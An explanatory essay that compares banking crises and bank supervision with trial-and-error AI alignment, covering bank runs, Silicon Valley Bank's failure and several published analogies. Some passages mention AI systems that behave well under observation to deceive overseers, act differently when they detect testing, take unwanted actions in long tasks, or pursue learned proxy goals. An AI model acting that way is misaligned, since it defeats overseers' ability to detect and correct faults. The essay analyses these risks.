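# Financial crises and AI alignment by trial and error

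## Banking crises and alignment by trial and error: the basic ideas

A banking crisis is a period in which many banks fail, or come close to failing, and lending to households and firms falls sharply. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) traces American bank failures back to 1863 and shows spikes in the Panic of 1893, the farm downturn of the 1920s, the Great Depression and the Global Financial Crisis of 2007–09. Much of the law that now governs banks was written after such crises. For example, Congress created federal deposit insurance after the banking collapse of the early 1930s and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, with its tougher capital rules and stress tests, after 2008.

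AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Some people who work on it expect to succeed the way engineers usually do, by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Bank regulators have also learned much of what they know from failures, so their record may provide evidence about how far trial and error can succeed.

### How a bank fails

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, mainly loans, and where the money to pay for it came from. Suppose a bank has loans worth 100, funded by 95 from depositors and 5 from its owners. The owners' 5 is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. When borrowers default, the loans lose value but the bank still owes depositors 95, so the whole loss comes out of capital.

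| | Loans | Owed to depositors | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a 3 per cent loss | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| After a 6 per cent loss | 94 | 95 | −1 |

In the last row the bank is insolvent because it owes more than it owns. Banks operate closer to insolvency than other companies do. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) put American commercial banks at about 8 dollars of debt for each dollar of owners' money, against 0.80 to 2.50 dollars for firms outside finance. The example bank has even more debt, at 19 dollars for each dollar of owners' money. A bank's assets are hard to value, and some of them, such as goodwill, are worth nothing once the bank is in trouble. When the European Central Bank assessed 130 banks in 2014, stricter definitions of capital would have cut some banks' capital ratios by more than 10 percentage points.

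A bank can also fail when its loans are good, because depositors can ask for their money on any day, while a mortgage is repaid over decades. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled this danger in 1983. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes their finding that a rumour of withdrawals, true or false, can be enough to start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw at the same time.

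The example bank shows why. Suppose its loans are sound and will eventually pay back 100, but a buyer in a hurry who does not know the borrowers will pay only 90 for them today. If every depositor withdraws at once, the bank has to sell the loans for 90, but it owes depositors 95. It pays in order of arrival, so the last people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore does best to withdraw first, even if she knows the loans are sound. If depositors expect each other to leave their money in, none of them has a reason to rush, and the bank repays everyone in full.

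Correia and colleagues reduce the matter to two thresholds. Let L be loans, D deposits, C cash, θ what each unit of loans finally pays, and ρ the share of value lost when the bank closes in a panic. The bank is insolvent, whether or not there is a run, when θ is below (D − C)/L. It is solvent but open to a self-fulfilling run when θ lies between that figure and (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). For the example bank, with no cash and a ρ of 10 per cent, the thresholds are 0.95 and about 1.06, so if its loans pay exactly 1, it is solvent but exposed to a run. More capital lowers both thresholds. Had the owners put in 10 and the depositors 90, the hurried sale would have raised just enough to repay every depositor, and they would have had no reason to run.

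Historically, the banks that failed after runs were mostly weak already. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. The weakest tenth of banks failed in 59 per cent of their runs, but the strongest tenth seldom failed. The strong banks survived by borrowing from other banks, raising new money from their owners or temporarily suspending withdrawals. The closest cases to a pure Diamond–Dybvig run are those that began with a false rumour or a misunderstanding. The researchers found 53 of these on national banks, and 11 per cent ended in failure, typically where the bank turned out to be weak or fraudulent. A run can in principle cause a solvent bank to fail. This seems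 to be uncommon in practice, though solvency is hard to judge during a panic.

One bank failure can lead to others in several ways. If the example bank sells its loans at 90, a neighbour with the same balance sheet and the same kind of loans has to justify still valuing them at 100, and at 90 it too would be insolvent. Depositors at other banks also become afraid. Correia and colleagues find that runs were more likely after runs on other banks in the same city, although runs of that kind ended in failure less often. Surviving banks stop making long loans and hold assets they can sell quickly. A crisis is systemic when failure spreads through so many financial firms that it impairs credit to the wider economy. In *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) notes that about 9,000 of America's 23,000 banks failed in the Great Depression. Ben Bernanke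 argued that bank failures made the Depression long as well as deep, because each one destroyed a lender's knowledge of its borrowers, which takes years to rebuild.

Governments have three main defences against banking crises. Regulators limit the risks that banks may take, including by requiring a minimum amount of capital, and supervisors check that banks comply. With deposit insurance, the government guarantees that depositors will get their money back, usually up to a limit, which removes their reason to run. As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to solvent firms when nobody else will, so that they can pay out cash without selling their loans at a loss.

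### Alignment and takeoff speed

Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They then adjust it, often by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers like those rated highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting system may not behave as they wanted, and they have to observe what it does to find out, because they cannot tell from its design.

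Iterative alignment is a strategy of trial and error in which developers deploy or test AI systems, find failures and correct them, one generation after another. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has adopted a version called "iterative deployment" and explains its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture human-level AI arriving at a single moment, so it at first withheld GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

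Takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, matters a great deal for alignment by trial and error. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains why this transition might accelerate. If a coding assistant does 1 per cent of the work of making the next AI, that AI arrives slightly sooner. Later AIs might do 5 per cent of the work, then 50, and one able to do everything a human researcher does could do all of it, faster and in millions of copies.

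Writers use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in different senses. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition but last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

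Iterative alignment depends on how many rounds of repair developers can complete while AI capabilities rise. Suppose that finding a failure, understanding it and confirming that a fix works takes six months. If capabilities rise over ten years, developers have time for twenty rounds. If the same rise takes one year, they have time for two, and if it takes a week, they have time for none. A faster rise also means that capabilities increase more between rounds. With twenty rounds, each system is only a little more capable than the one on which developers tested the last fix, but with two, it may be very different.

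### The loop, and where it can break

The AI alignment essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes ordinary engineering as a cycle of trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. We can divide this cycle into five steps: build, observe, diagnose, change and check.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of trial and error. When some OpenAI staff used a model built for long-running tasks, it took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had caught, and the company paused access. It concluded that judging each action separately was too narrow, because the danger could lie in what a sequence of actions was leading to. It changed the training, added monitoring of whole sequences, and wrote new tests based on the incidents before restoring limited access. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to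 safer behaviour in real use, but this is its own assessment.

Any of the five steps can break, and the essay supplies an example for most of them.

Trial and error is safe only if the builders survive each attempt. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, the system that makes the jump has to be aligned the first time. Using it would be a critical try, the first use of an AI system that could cause irrecoverable harm if misaligned.

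Observation fails when problems stay hidden. The essay gives the example of a software executive who pays developers for every change that reduces the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers get a worse product. The author thinks RLHF has the same flaw because it fixes some faults that raters notice but favours those they systematically miss. A capable system might also behave well under observation to deceive its overseers. Other harms are slow. Leaded petrol did its damage over decades and on a scale that no laboratory trial would have reached.

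People can fail to diagnose a problem even when they can see the evidence. Suppose a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode, another says the ceremony lets people see distant places, and the lord does not know enough to tell which of them is right. Developers who ask a more capable AI to explain a worrying result could be in the same position.

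At the fourth step, developers may remove a symptom without fixing its cause. The author considers this one of the most likely ways for alignment to go wrong. An organisation sees a problem early, trains the system until the problem no longer shows, and ends up with a problem that is harder to notice. Checking is then the last defence, and it is weak if the developers test the repair with the same measure they trained on. All of these examples are analogies, which show that the loop can break in these ways but not how often it does.

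### The same steps in supervising a bank

Bank supervision follows the same kind of loop. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is one of several bank supervisors in the country, and its *Supervisory Developments* describes its procedure. Examiners inspect and rate a bank, generally every 12 to 18 months if it is in satisfactory condition. When they find a serious weakness, they send the bank's managers and board a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written order that describes the weakness and what a sound state would look like.

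| Step | AI developer | Bank supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | Trains a system and puts it to use | Lets a bank lend and grow under the rules in force |
| Observe | Watches for unwanted behaviour in tests and in use | Examines the bank and monitors it between examinations |
| Diagnose | Works out what caused the behaviour | Decides whether a weakness threatens the bank |
| Change | Retrains the system or adds safeguards | Orders a repair, and may lower the bank's rating or take enforcement action |
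| Check | Tests again, before and after release | Confirms that the repair is complete and closes the finding |

The sequence also runs on a larger scale, when a crisis leads legislators to change the rules for every bank at once.

Several of the steps went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with close ties to technology firms. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, stricter standards did not apply to the bank during that growth. Examiners rated its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, as "strong" based on limited reviews designed for smaller firms. The bank also changed the assumptions in its risk models so that the measured risk fell, much like the developers with the dashboard. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how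 it handled the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

The bank was also slow to fix the problems that supervisors found. The Federal Reserve issued it 54 findings from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open when it failed, triple the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). One of these concerned faults that examiners had identified in November 2021 in the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency. Sixteen months later, the bank had corrected only some of them. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's regulator closed the bank that day, before the money could leave. GAO (2023), the audit office of Congress, also concluded that regulators had not escalated in time. The Federal Reserve's review found that higher regulatory requirements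 would probably have made the bank more resilient, but might not have saved it.

Supervisors have since changed how they carry out the final step. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026) found that examiners were closing findings several months after banks submitted evidence of repair, mainly because staff waited for the next annual review of many banks together. Under the *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), examiners now rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a repair, unless the auditors are ineffective or have not done the work. Examiners close the finding as soon as the repair is complete, without testing whether it lasts, and issue a new finding if it does not.

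## The comparison and the argument that rests on it

People have compared AI with finance for at least thirteen years and drawn very different lessons. Some treat the 2008 crisis as a sign that governments will mishandle AI. Others think financial regulation can guide AI regulators, and a few doubt that tools made for regulating bankers will work on AI.

### The 2013 study

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, asked how well policy-makers would handle the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the thinking that people can. It commissioned Jonah Sinick to look for answers in past events. He and MIRI listed six features of AGI that a good historical parallel should share, and he compared the 2008 financial crisis with each.

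| What a good parallel shares with AGI | How the 2008 crisis compares |
| --- | --- |
| The threat arrives at a time that is hard to predict | Crises surprise people almost by definition, but they recur with some regularity |
| The world has very little experience of the threat | 2008 was new in degree, in some ways, but not in kind |
| A good outcome may require difficult global coordination | A fairly strong match, though the coordination needed was national |
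| Preparing may take a lot of careful work in advance | Sinick did not look deeply enough to judge |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem | Almost nobody's life was at stake and some key figures earned large bonuses, but officials had reputations to protect |
| Failure would be a global disaster, and success a global benefit | Smaller than the danger from AI, but closer to it than the other cases he examined |

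Sinick concluded that the poor decisions before 2008 were a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully. The crisis cost Americans alone an estimated $13 trillion. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who therefore had reason to prevent it but did not.

Sinick also thought that the causes of the failure could recur with AI. Powerful people had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters. For example, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and others ignored the regulator Brooksley Born when she warned about excessive borrowing. Some risks were also no agency's responsibility, so each official could leave them to someone else. Sinick expected people who thought AI was likely to kill them to act, but thought that those who considered the danger small might behave as officials did before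 2008.

MIRI acknowledged that the study was shallow and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick's account of the crisis came from a single book, *After the Music Stopped* by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. One reader recommended research attributing the crisis mainly to over-optimism about house prices. If that is right, better coordination between agencies might not have helped much, because they would have had the same mistaken belief.

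Sinick's comparison has two other limits that more reading would not have fixed. He asked whether officials saw one crisis coming, but iterative alignment depends on whether people get better at preventing failures after living through several. He also chose a crisis that happened, and to judge how well policy-makers handle financial danger, we would also have to count the crises they prevented, which are much harder to find.

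### Later comparisons

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) drew a blunter parallel on 7 May 2026 in a hiring notice titled *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. The notice opens by recounting a speech that Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave to central bankers at the annual Jackson Hole symposium in August 2005. Rajan argued that a decade of financial innovation had not made the world safer. He said financial products had become too complex for their creators to understand, risk had moved to firms that supervisors did not watch, and executives' pay rewarded short-term results. By CeSIA's account, Summers called the premise slightly Luddite and largely misguided.

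CeSIA then lists faults that people had identified before 2008 but nobody had corrected. Banks used their own statistical models to calibrate their capital requirements. Supervisors in a voluntary programme could examine a firm's books but could not compel it to change. Firms paid the agencies that rated their products, and lobbyists shaped which activities the rules covered. CeSIA concludes that the same is happening with AI and calls for binding rules instead of voluntary commitments.

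The comparison does not match each fault with a counterpart in AI, although some matches are easy to propose. For example, a developer that judges the safety of its own system is much like a bank that sets its own capital requirement. The date is the weaker part of the comparison. "2006" implies a crash about two years away, but the listed faults don't support a timetable, because faults like these can persist for a long time before they cause a crash.

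Other writers have looked to finance for ways to manage AI's risks. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, a 2023 article in the French business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge, starts by noting that both industries rely on opaque mathematical models, which executives barely understand and boards and regulators understand even less. The article recommends outside oversight, stress tests and independent risk officers inside AI firms, all of which banks already have. It also considers AI harder to manage in some ways. Regulators know the types of risk that banks face, but AI has no past crises to supply data. Large banks must hold enough cash to survive for 30 days, which gives governments that long to coordinate, but a serious AI emergency might allow one day at most.

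In July 2026, the financial-law scholar Philipp Paech wrote in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that the parallels between finance and the digital economy are "structural, not cosmetic". Both industries cross borders that regulators cannot and change faster than the law, and their firms know far more than supervisors do. Before 2008, about $60 trillion of bank-like business took place almost entirely outside regulators' view. Paech thinks the reforms after 2008 worked where governments backed them with new powers, better data and skilled staff. He expects digital regulation to be harder because financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, while governments disagree about what they want from digital firms, since privacy, competition and free expression can conflict.

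In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, presented at Jackson Hole in August 2026, Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that finance's existing ideas are enough for AI agents. Economists already study what happens when someone delegates a task to an agent who knows more, such as a fund manager. The investor may not know how hard the manager is working, but she understands what shirking is and can write a contract against it. An AI agent may work with concepts that people cannot translate into their own, which Brunnermeier calls "asymmetric understanding". The investor could not then fully specify what the agent should pursue, and could not check what it is pursuing.

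His example is a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates to earn good returns for the risk it takes. Holding long-term bonds worked throughout that period, so the system may learn to hold them as a goal in itself and competently keep doing so when rates rise. He describes this as a downside scenario and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

Rajan, whose 2005 warning CeSIA invokes, was more reserved about AI. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asked whether people are really less prone than AI to misalignment and inexplicable behaviour. Finance already copes with both in people. A lender who cannot predict a borrower asks for collateral, and a firm that distrusts its managers makes them invest their own money. Rajan also had three chatbots rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" and got three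 different verses, which he took as a sign that differently built systems may not all act alike in a crisis. This is thin evidence, and Paech reports that regulators fear that firms relying on the same models will move together. Rajan concluded that policy changes need more experience and debate.

In an online discussion about banning AGI, one participant expected a ban to be much easier than regulating finance, because there may be fewer than 20 firms in the Western world to watch if AGI costs more than a billion dollars to build. Another replied that the financial equivalent of humans losing control of the future to AI probably happened "around the point of John Law", three centuries ago.

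After Louis XIV died in 1715 and left France deep in debt, the Scottish financier Law persuaded the regent to let him open a bank that issued paper notes. He also ran a trading company, whose shares rose to very high prices and collapsed in 1720. The blog essay *what hell what terror* (2008) explains why his ideas outlasted the crash. When money meant coin, the supply of gold and silver limited how far commerce could grow. Law's credit money was backed only by a promise, so bankers could create more of it and build many new kinds of loans on it.

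The participant who named Law did not explain the choice. They may have meant that once money rested on promises, nobody could undo the change and regulators could only manage its consequences. If so, the history of bank regulation begins too late to show anyone preventing a loss of control. But France recovered from Law's collapse, and governments have since restricted, rescued and closed banks, so any loss of control was partial. The participant's other point applies more easily to AI: in both fields, each step brings a reward. AI might first prevent car accidents, then keep soldiers out of danger, then cure cancer, and stopping would not look attractive at any stage.

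### When an analogy is evidence

Finance is one of many possible parallels. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists others that writers have used for AI, including fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain, the internet and aviation. Writers can pick a parallel that fits the outcome they expect, such as 2008 for disaster or an industry with a better safety record for success. They can also draw different lessons from the same history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several take the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as a warning, while another uses the ideas behind the plan as a model for governing AI.

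A resemblance is evidence when the mechanism that produced the outcome in one case is also at work in the other. A shared story is much weaker evidence. "An expert gave a warning, powerful people dismissed it, and disaster followed" fits Jackson Hole in 2005, but people also dismiss warnings that come to nothing, and hardly anyone retells those.

Another claim is that firms that measure their own risk will drift towards flattering measurements if they profit from a low reading. Silicon Valley Bank did this with its risk models. An AI developer that writes the safety tests for its own product has a similar incentive. We can check whether the same thing happens in AI by seeing whether systems do worse on tests written by outsiders.

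Brunnermeier's definition of understanding suggests a more exact test. A person understands something, relative to a question, if adding further correct detail would not change the answer. Let M be a simplified picture of the world and M′ any correct, more detailed version of it. Let i be a change that someone might make to the world, and a(M, i) the answer that M gives after that change. M is good enough when

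‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every such M′ and every i that the question covers, where ε is the error we can tolerate. One more detail could always overturn the answer, so we can refute a claim to understanding but never finally confirm it.

We can treat an analogy the same way. Suppose someone uses the 2008 crisis to predict that AI firms will take reckless risks. Some bankers in that crisis expected a government rescue. If AI firms don't expect one, and accounting for this changes the prediction, the original comparison left out something important.

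MIRI's six features mostly describe the setting of the problem, so they are a poor guide to why things go wrong. A past event could match AGI on all six and still go wrong for a reason unrelated to AI. The study was better protected against selective choice of cases, since Sinick compared several using the same list. He also looked briefly at ozone-damaging chemicals, where policy-makers may have acted surprisingly fast. A reader who cites his verdict on 2008 should mention that case too.

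Hatz makes the best case for looser comparisons. She finds that researchers use the nuclear analogy productively even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It gives them a vocabulary for rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Comparisons with finance can help in all these ways even if finance and AI don't share a mechanism. But using finance to forecast whether trial and error will work in AI requires a shared mechanism, because the forecast depends on the same causes producing the same result.

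### Three arguments from finance

People draw three different conclusions about iterative alignment from the record of finance. The hopeful argument has these premises:

1. Finance has failed repeatedly, and societies have survived each failure.
2. After failures, people worked out what had gone wrong and changed the rules.
3. Those changes made finance safer than it would otherwise have been.
4. AI developers can also survive their failures, diagnose them and correct them.

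Therefore, trial and error can make advanced AI safe.

According to chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane applies similar reasoning to regulation and thinks that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what it costs. That advice works only if the experience is survivable, which is part of premise 4. The argument's step from "safer" to "safe" is also unsupported. Deposit insurance could make banks much safer and still leave occasional crises, which are tolerable if countries recover.

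The warning argument uses the same history:

1. Finance has had many failures to learn from over several centuries.
2. The people involved had strong reasons to learn, because crises are expensive.
3. Finance still has serious crises.
4. Whatever stops finance from learning fully is also present in AI.

Therefore, many rounds of trial and error will not be enough to make AI safe.

Premises 1 to 3 alone support the modest conclusion that repeated tries and a motive to learn do not guarantee safety. Predicting failure in AI requires premise 4, which needs evidence about particular mechanisms, such as forgetting and evasion of rules.

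An opponent can also question what premise 3 shows. Governments do not try to prevent every bank failure, because rules strict enough to do so would also prevent much useful lending. INSEAD Knowledge, for instance, has raised the concern that stricter European rules have made banks there less profitable than American ones. Some crises may therefore reflect a level of risk that societies accepted, and those crises would be weaker evidence that societies cannot learn.

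The third argument is a fortiori, Latin for "from the stronger". If a strong swimmer cannot cross a river, a weaker one should not expect to. Its premises are:

1. Finance has cushions. Its failures are survivable, governments can share out the losses, and authorities can step in afterwards.
2. Finance still has serious crises.
3. Advanced AI will lack some or all of these cushions.

Therefore, trial and error will do worse in AI than it has in finance.

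### Hidden premises in the a fortiori argument

The argument assumes that finance and AI face the same kind of problem and that finance has no handicaps that AI lacks, but finance has several such handicaps.

One difference is the number of firms. The United States alone has had thousands of banks at a time, and a rule has to work on all of them. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI, regulators could watch each closely, and a company that discovers a fault could warn the others directly. This advantage depends on such AI being expensive to build. The participant who estimated fewer than 20 firms also conceded that policy would probably not help much if as many people could build AGI as can run hedge funds. Concentration also adds a risk. Paech notes that trouble at one supplier of models or computing power would spread to everyone who depends on it.

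Another handicap is that nobody can rerun a financial crisis. Economists still disagree about the causes of 2008 partly because they cannot replay it with tighter mortgage lending. A developer can put the same AI system in the same situation thousands of times, change one thing, and compare the results. This should make diagnosis much easier, but a test helps only if the system behaves in it as it would in use. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring or testing. Developers also cannot practise an irrecoverable failure, so they can rerun only smaller ones and must hope that the lessons carry over.

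Financial reform also often needs legislation, while an AI developer can retrain or withdraw a system without asking anyone, as OpenAI did with its model for long-running tasks. But competitors do not have to adopt one company's fix. Requiring every developer to adopt it takes a law or an agreement, and AI then loses much of its advantage. Paech reports that by May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone their toughest obligations on high-risk AI, some until 2028.

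The argument also assumes that cushions make failures rarer. They make failures less damaging, and by keeping the system running, they give people another chance to learn. But they can also cause failures, because bankers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. An AI developer with no hope of rescue might take fewer risks than a bank does, if it believed the danger was real.

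A simple calculation separates how often failures happen from how bad they are. Let f be the chance of a serious failure in each round of development and s the chance that such a failure is irrecoverable. If the rounds are independent and the odds stay the same, the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure in n rounds is

1 − (1 − f·s)ⁿ.

If f is 10 per cent, s is 50 per cent and there are ten rounds, the result is about 40 per cent. If AI's advantages cut f to 1 per cent, the result falls to about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on f, which the argument leaves open. A lack of cushions raises s, but "AI will do worse" seems to be a claim about f as well, and AI's handicaps and advantages could raise or lower f.

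A more careful version avoids this problem. In finance, s is close to zero because economies recover from banking crises, even if slowly and at great cost, so a high f is tolerable. If s is much higher for advanced AI, the same f would be unacceptable, and iterative alignment would have to prevent serious failures far more reliably than financial regulation has. This version does not assume that AI developers learn as badly as bankers and regulators do. It still needs evidence that some AI failures would be irrecoverable, and that the first of them would come before developers had learned enough from smaller failures to prevent it.

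## How each crisis taught one lesson

Learning a lesson from a crisis requires a diagnosis of what went wrong, a rule that follows from the diagnosis, and evidence that the rule prevents that kind of failure. Legislators may pass a law based on a mistaken diagnosis, or pass a good one and never find out whether it worked. Even a lesson that has all three may apply only to the kind of failure it came from.

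### Three American crises

The United States has gone through this sequence three times in a century, as Barr describes in his speech. Before the Great Depression, the rules had fallen behind what banks were doing. National banks could not deal in company shares, so they set up affiliates that did, which federal regulators left alone. Many banks had little capital, and many states banned branches, which made a bank dependent on one town's economy.

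After the bank failures of the early 1930s, Congress created deposit insurance to stop ordinary savers from panicking. It separated commercial banking, which takes deposits and makes loans, from investment banking, which issues and trades securities. It also set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the stock market. Bank failures fell from more than 5,000 in 1930 to 1932 to nine in 1934, according to the economist Paul Seabright in *Still Fighting Yesterday's Economic War* (RealClearMarkets, 2011).

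The next crisis began among savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent the money as mortgages at rates fixed for decades. Suppose an S&L had lent at 6 per cent while paying savers 4. When interest rates rose, it might have had to pay savers 10 per cent to keep them, while its old mortgages still brought in 6. It would lose money every year even if every borrower paid on time.

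Congress, the states and the regulators hoped that S&Ls would grow out of these losses, so they let S&Ls make riskier loans, including on commercial property, and lowered the capital they had to hold. But the owners of an insolvent S&L have already lost their money, so they have little to lose by gambling and could be rescued if the gamble succeeds. The number of S&Ls fell from just under 4,000 in 1980 to fewer than 3,000 in 1989, of which over 500 were insolvent. Dealing with the failed ones cost $160 billion, roughly 5 per cent of a year's national output. More than 1,600 banks also failed between 1980 and 1994, at a cost of another $36 billion. Congress then tightened capital and accounting rules, limited what these lenders could invest in and gave regulators more enforcement power.

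Barr thinks these changes brought stability for some time. The economist Charles Calomiris, writing for the Cato Institute in 2018, says the laws of 1989 and 1991 promised to fix the capital rules but failed. Both could be right, because weak capital rules do little visible harm until asset prices fall.

House prices roughly doubled between 1997 and 2006, and mortgage debt grew even more. Lenders sold their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities. Investors wanted so many of these that lenders lowered their standards, and rating agencies still rated the securities highly. Large financial firms increasingly relied on short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. When house prices fell and their short-term lenders stopped renewing the loans, several of the firms collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened bank capital, addressed risks that banks had kept off their balance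 sheets, and required stress tests, in which supervisors estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

*The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2024) puts more blame on government support for risky mortgages. From 1992 Congress pressed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, to finance more loans to poorer households. The companies responded by accepting smaller down payments and less proof of income. In his Cato Institute article, Calomiris objects that Dodd-Frank did not change the status of either company, and that any mortgage they bought automatically met the law's new safety standards. Barney Frank, one of the law's two namesakes, called this "the loophole that ate the standard". If Calomiris is right about the cause, Congress left half of the problem in place.

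| Crisis | What failed | What legislators concluded | What they enacted | Where the next weakness lay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930s | About 9,000 of 23,000 banks | Small depositors panic, and banks had speculated | Deposit insurance, separation of commercial and investment banking, the SEC | Lenders with long fixed-rate mortgages, and later deposits too large to insure |
| 1980s and early 1990s | Roughly a quarter of S&Ls and over 1,600 banks | Loose rules had let weak lenders gamble and stay open | Stricter capital and accounting rules, limits on investments, stronger enforcement | Mortgage securities, derivatives and short-term borrowing by large firms |
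| 2007–08 | Several of the largest financial firms | Large firms had too little capital and had hidden risks | Dodd-Frank, including stress tests and stronger capital rules | Uninsured deposits that can leave within a day, as at Silicon Valley Bank |

### From depositors to professional lenders

Before the 2008 crisis, deposit insurance in the United States covered up to $100,000 for each depositor at a bank. A company with $50 million to keep safe for a week could insure almost none of it at one bank. It could instead use a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the company buys securities from a financial firm in the evening and the firm buys them back the next morning at a slightly higher price. This works much like an overnight deposit, except that the company holds the securities as collateral.

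By the late 2000s, Seabright reports, this market was at least as large as regulated banking, which held roughly $11.5 trillion. Regulators limited the risks that banks took with insured deposits, because insured savers have no reason to care how much risk their bank takes. Regulators gave much more freedom to firms that borrowed from professional investors, because they thought those investors would look after their own money.

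Professional lenders can still run. Suppose a firm holds securities worth 100, funded with 5 from its owners and 95 from overnight repo, the most its lenders will provide with a safety margin of 5 per cent. After bad news about mortgages, the lenders ask for 10 per cent. The owners' 5 can now support only 50 of securities, because 10 per cent of 50 is 5, so the firm has to sell half of its securities that day. If other firms are selling the same securities and it gets 10 per cent less than they were worth, it loses the owners' whole 5.

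Barr describes another way banks were exposed. Many set up separate vehicles that bought the banks' assets and paid for them by selling short-term debt. This took the assets off the banks' balance sheets, so the banks did not need the usual capital against them. The main buyers of the debt were money market funds, which are extremely sensitive to any delay in payment because their own investors can withdraw.

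Deposit insurance passes the three-part test for the failure Congress had in mind. It followed from a diagnosis, and most runs by small savers stopped. But the underlying weakness was that banks fund long-term loans with money that its owners can withdraw at any moment. Insurance removed small savers' reason to withdraw, and financial firms then raised a great deal of money from groups it did not cover.

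But Calomiris and Jaremski say that research across many countries has generally found that creating or expanding deposit insurance increases risk in the financial system. They cite a study of weak Texas banks that could keep making risky property loans in the 1980s because their depositors were insured. The 1933 remedy may therefore have helped cause the next crisis on the list.

### Seabright's and Romano's criticisms

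In *We learned wrong lessons from the 1930s*, a 2010 column in SHINE, Seabright argues that crisis after crisis has exposed weaknesses in rules based on the lessons of an earlier one. The post-war rules assumed that banks fail mainly because depositors panic, although most banks that failed in the 1930s were badly managed. That fits the newspaper evidence on runs, in which strong banks seldom failed. The rules also assumed that only small depositors panic. Officials came to believe that the system would look after itself if they kept up confidence. They were alarmed when technology shares crashed around 2000, but asked few hard questions when a housing boom restored confidence.

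Seabright's claim has two readings. The weaker is that the next crisis tends to come from wherever the rules do not reach, which is likely with any rules that work. If a homeowner fits a good lock to the front door, later burglars will use the window, but the lock may still have prevented many burglaries. The stronger reading is that rules push risk elsewhere until the total danger is as great as before. Seabright offers some support for this, since he thinks repo and similar markets would not have grown so fast without the 1930s rules. But to establish it, we would need to know whether crises overall became less frequent or less harmful.

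The law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that a crisis forces Congress to act before anyone understands what happened. Voters and the media want a response, so legislators who want re-election pass something quickly. They have no time to design a remedy, so they take proposals that campaigners had already written for other purposes. The resulting law is hard to amend.

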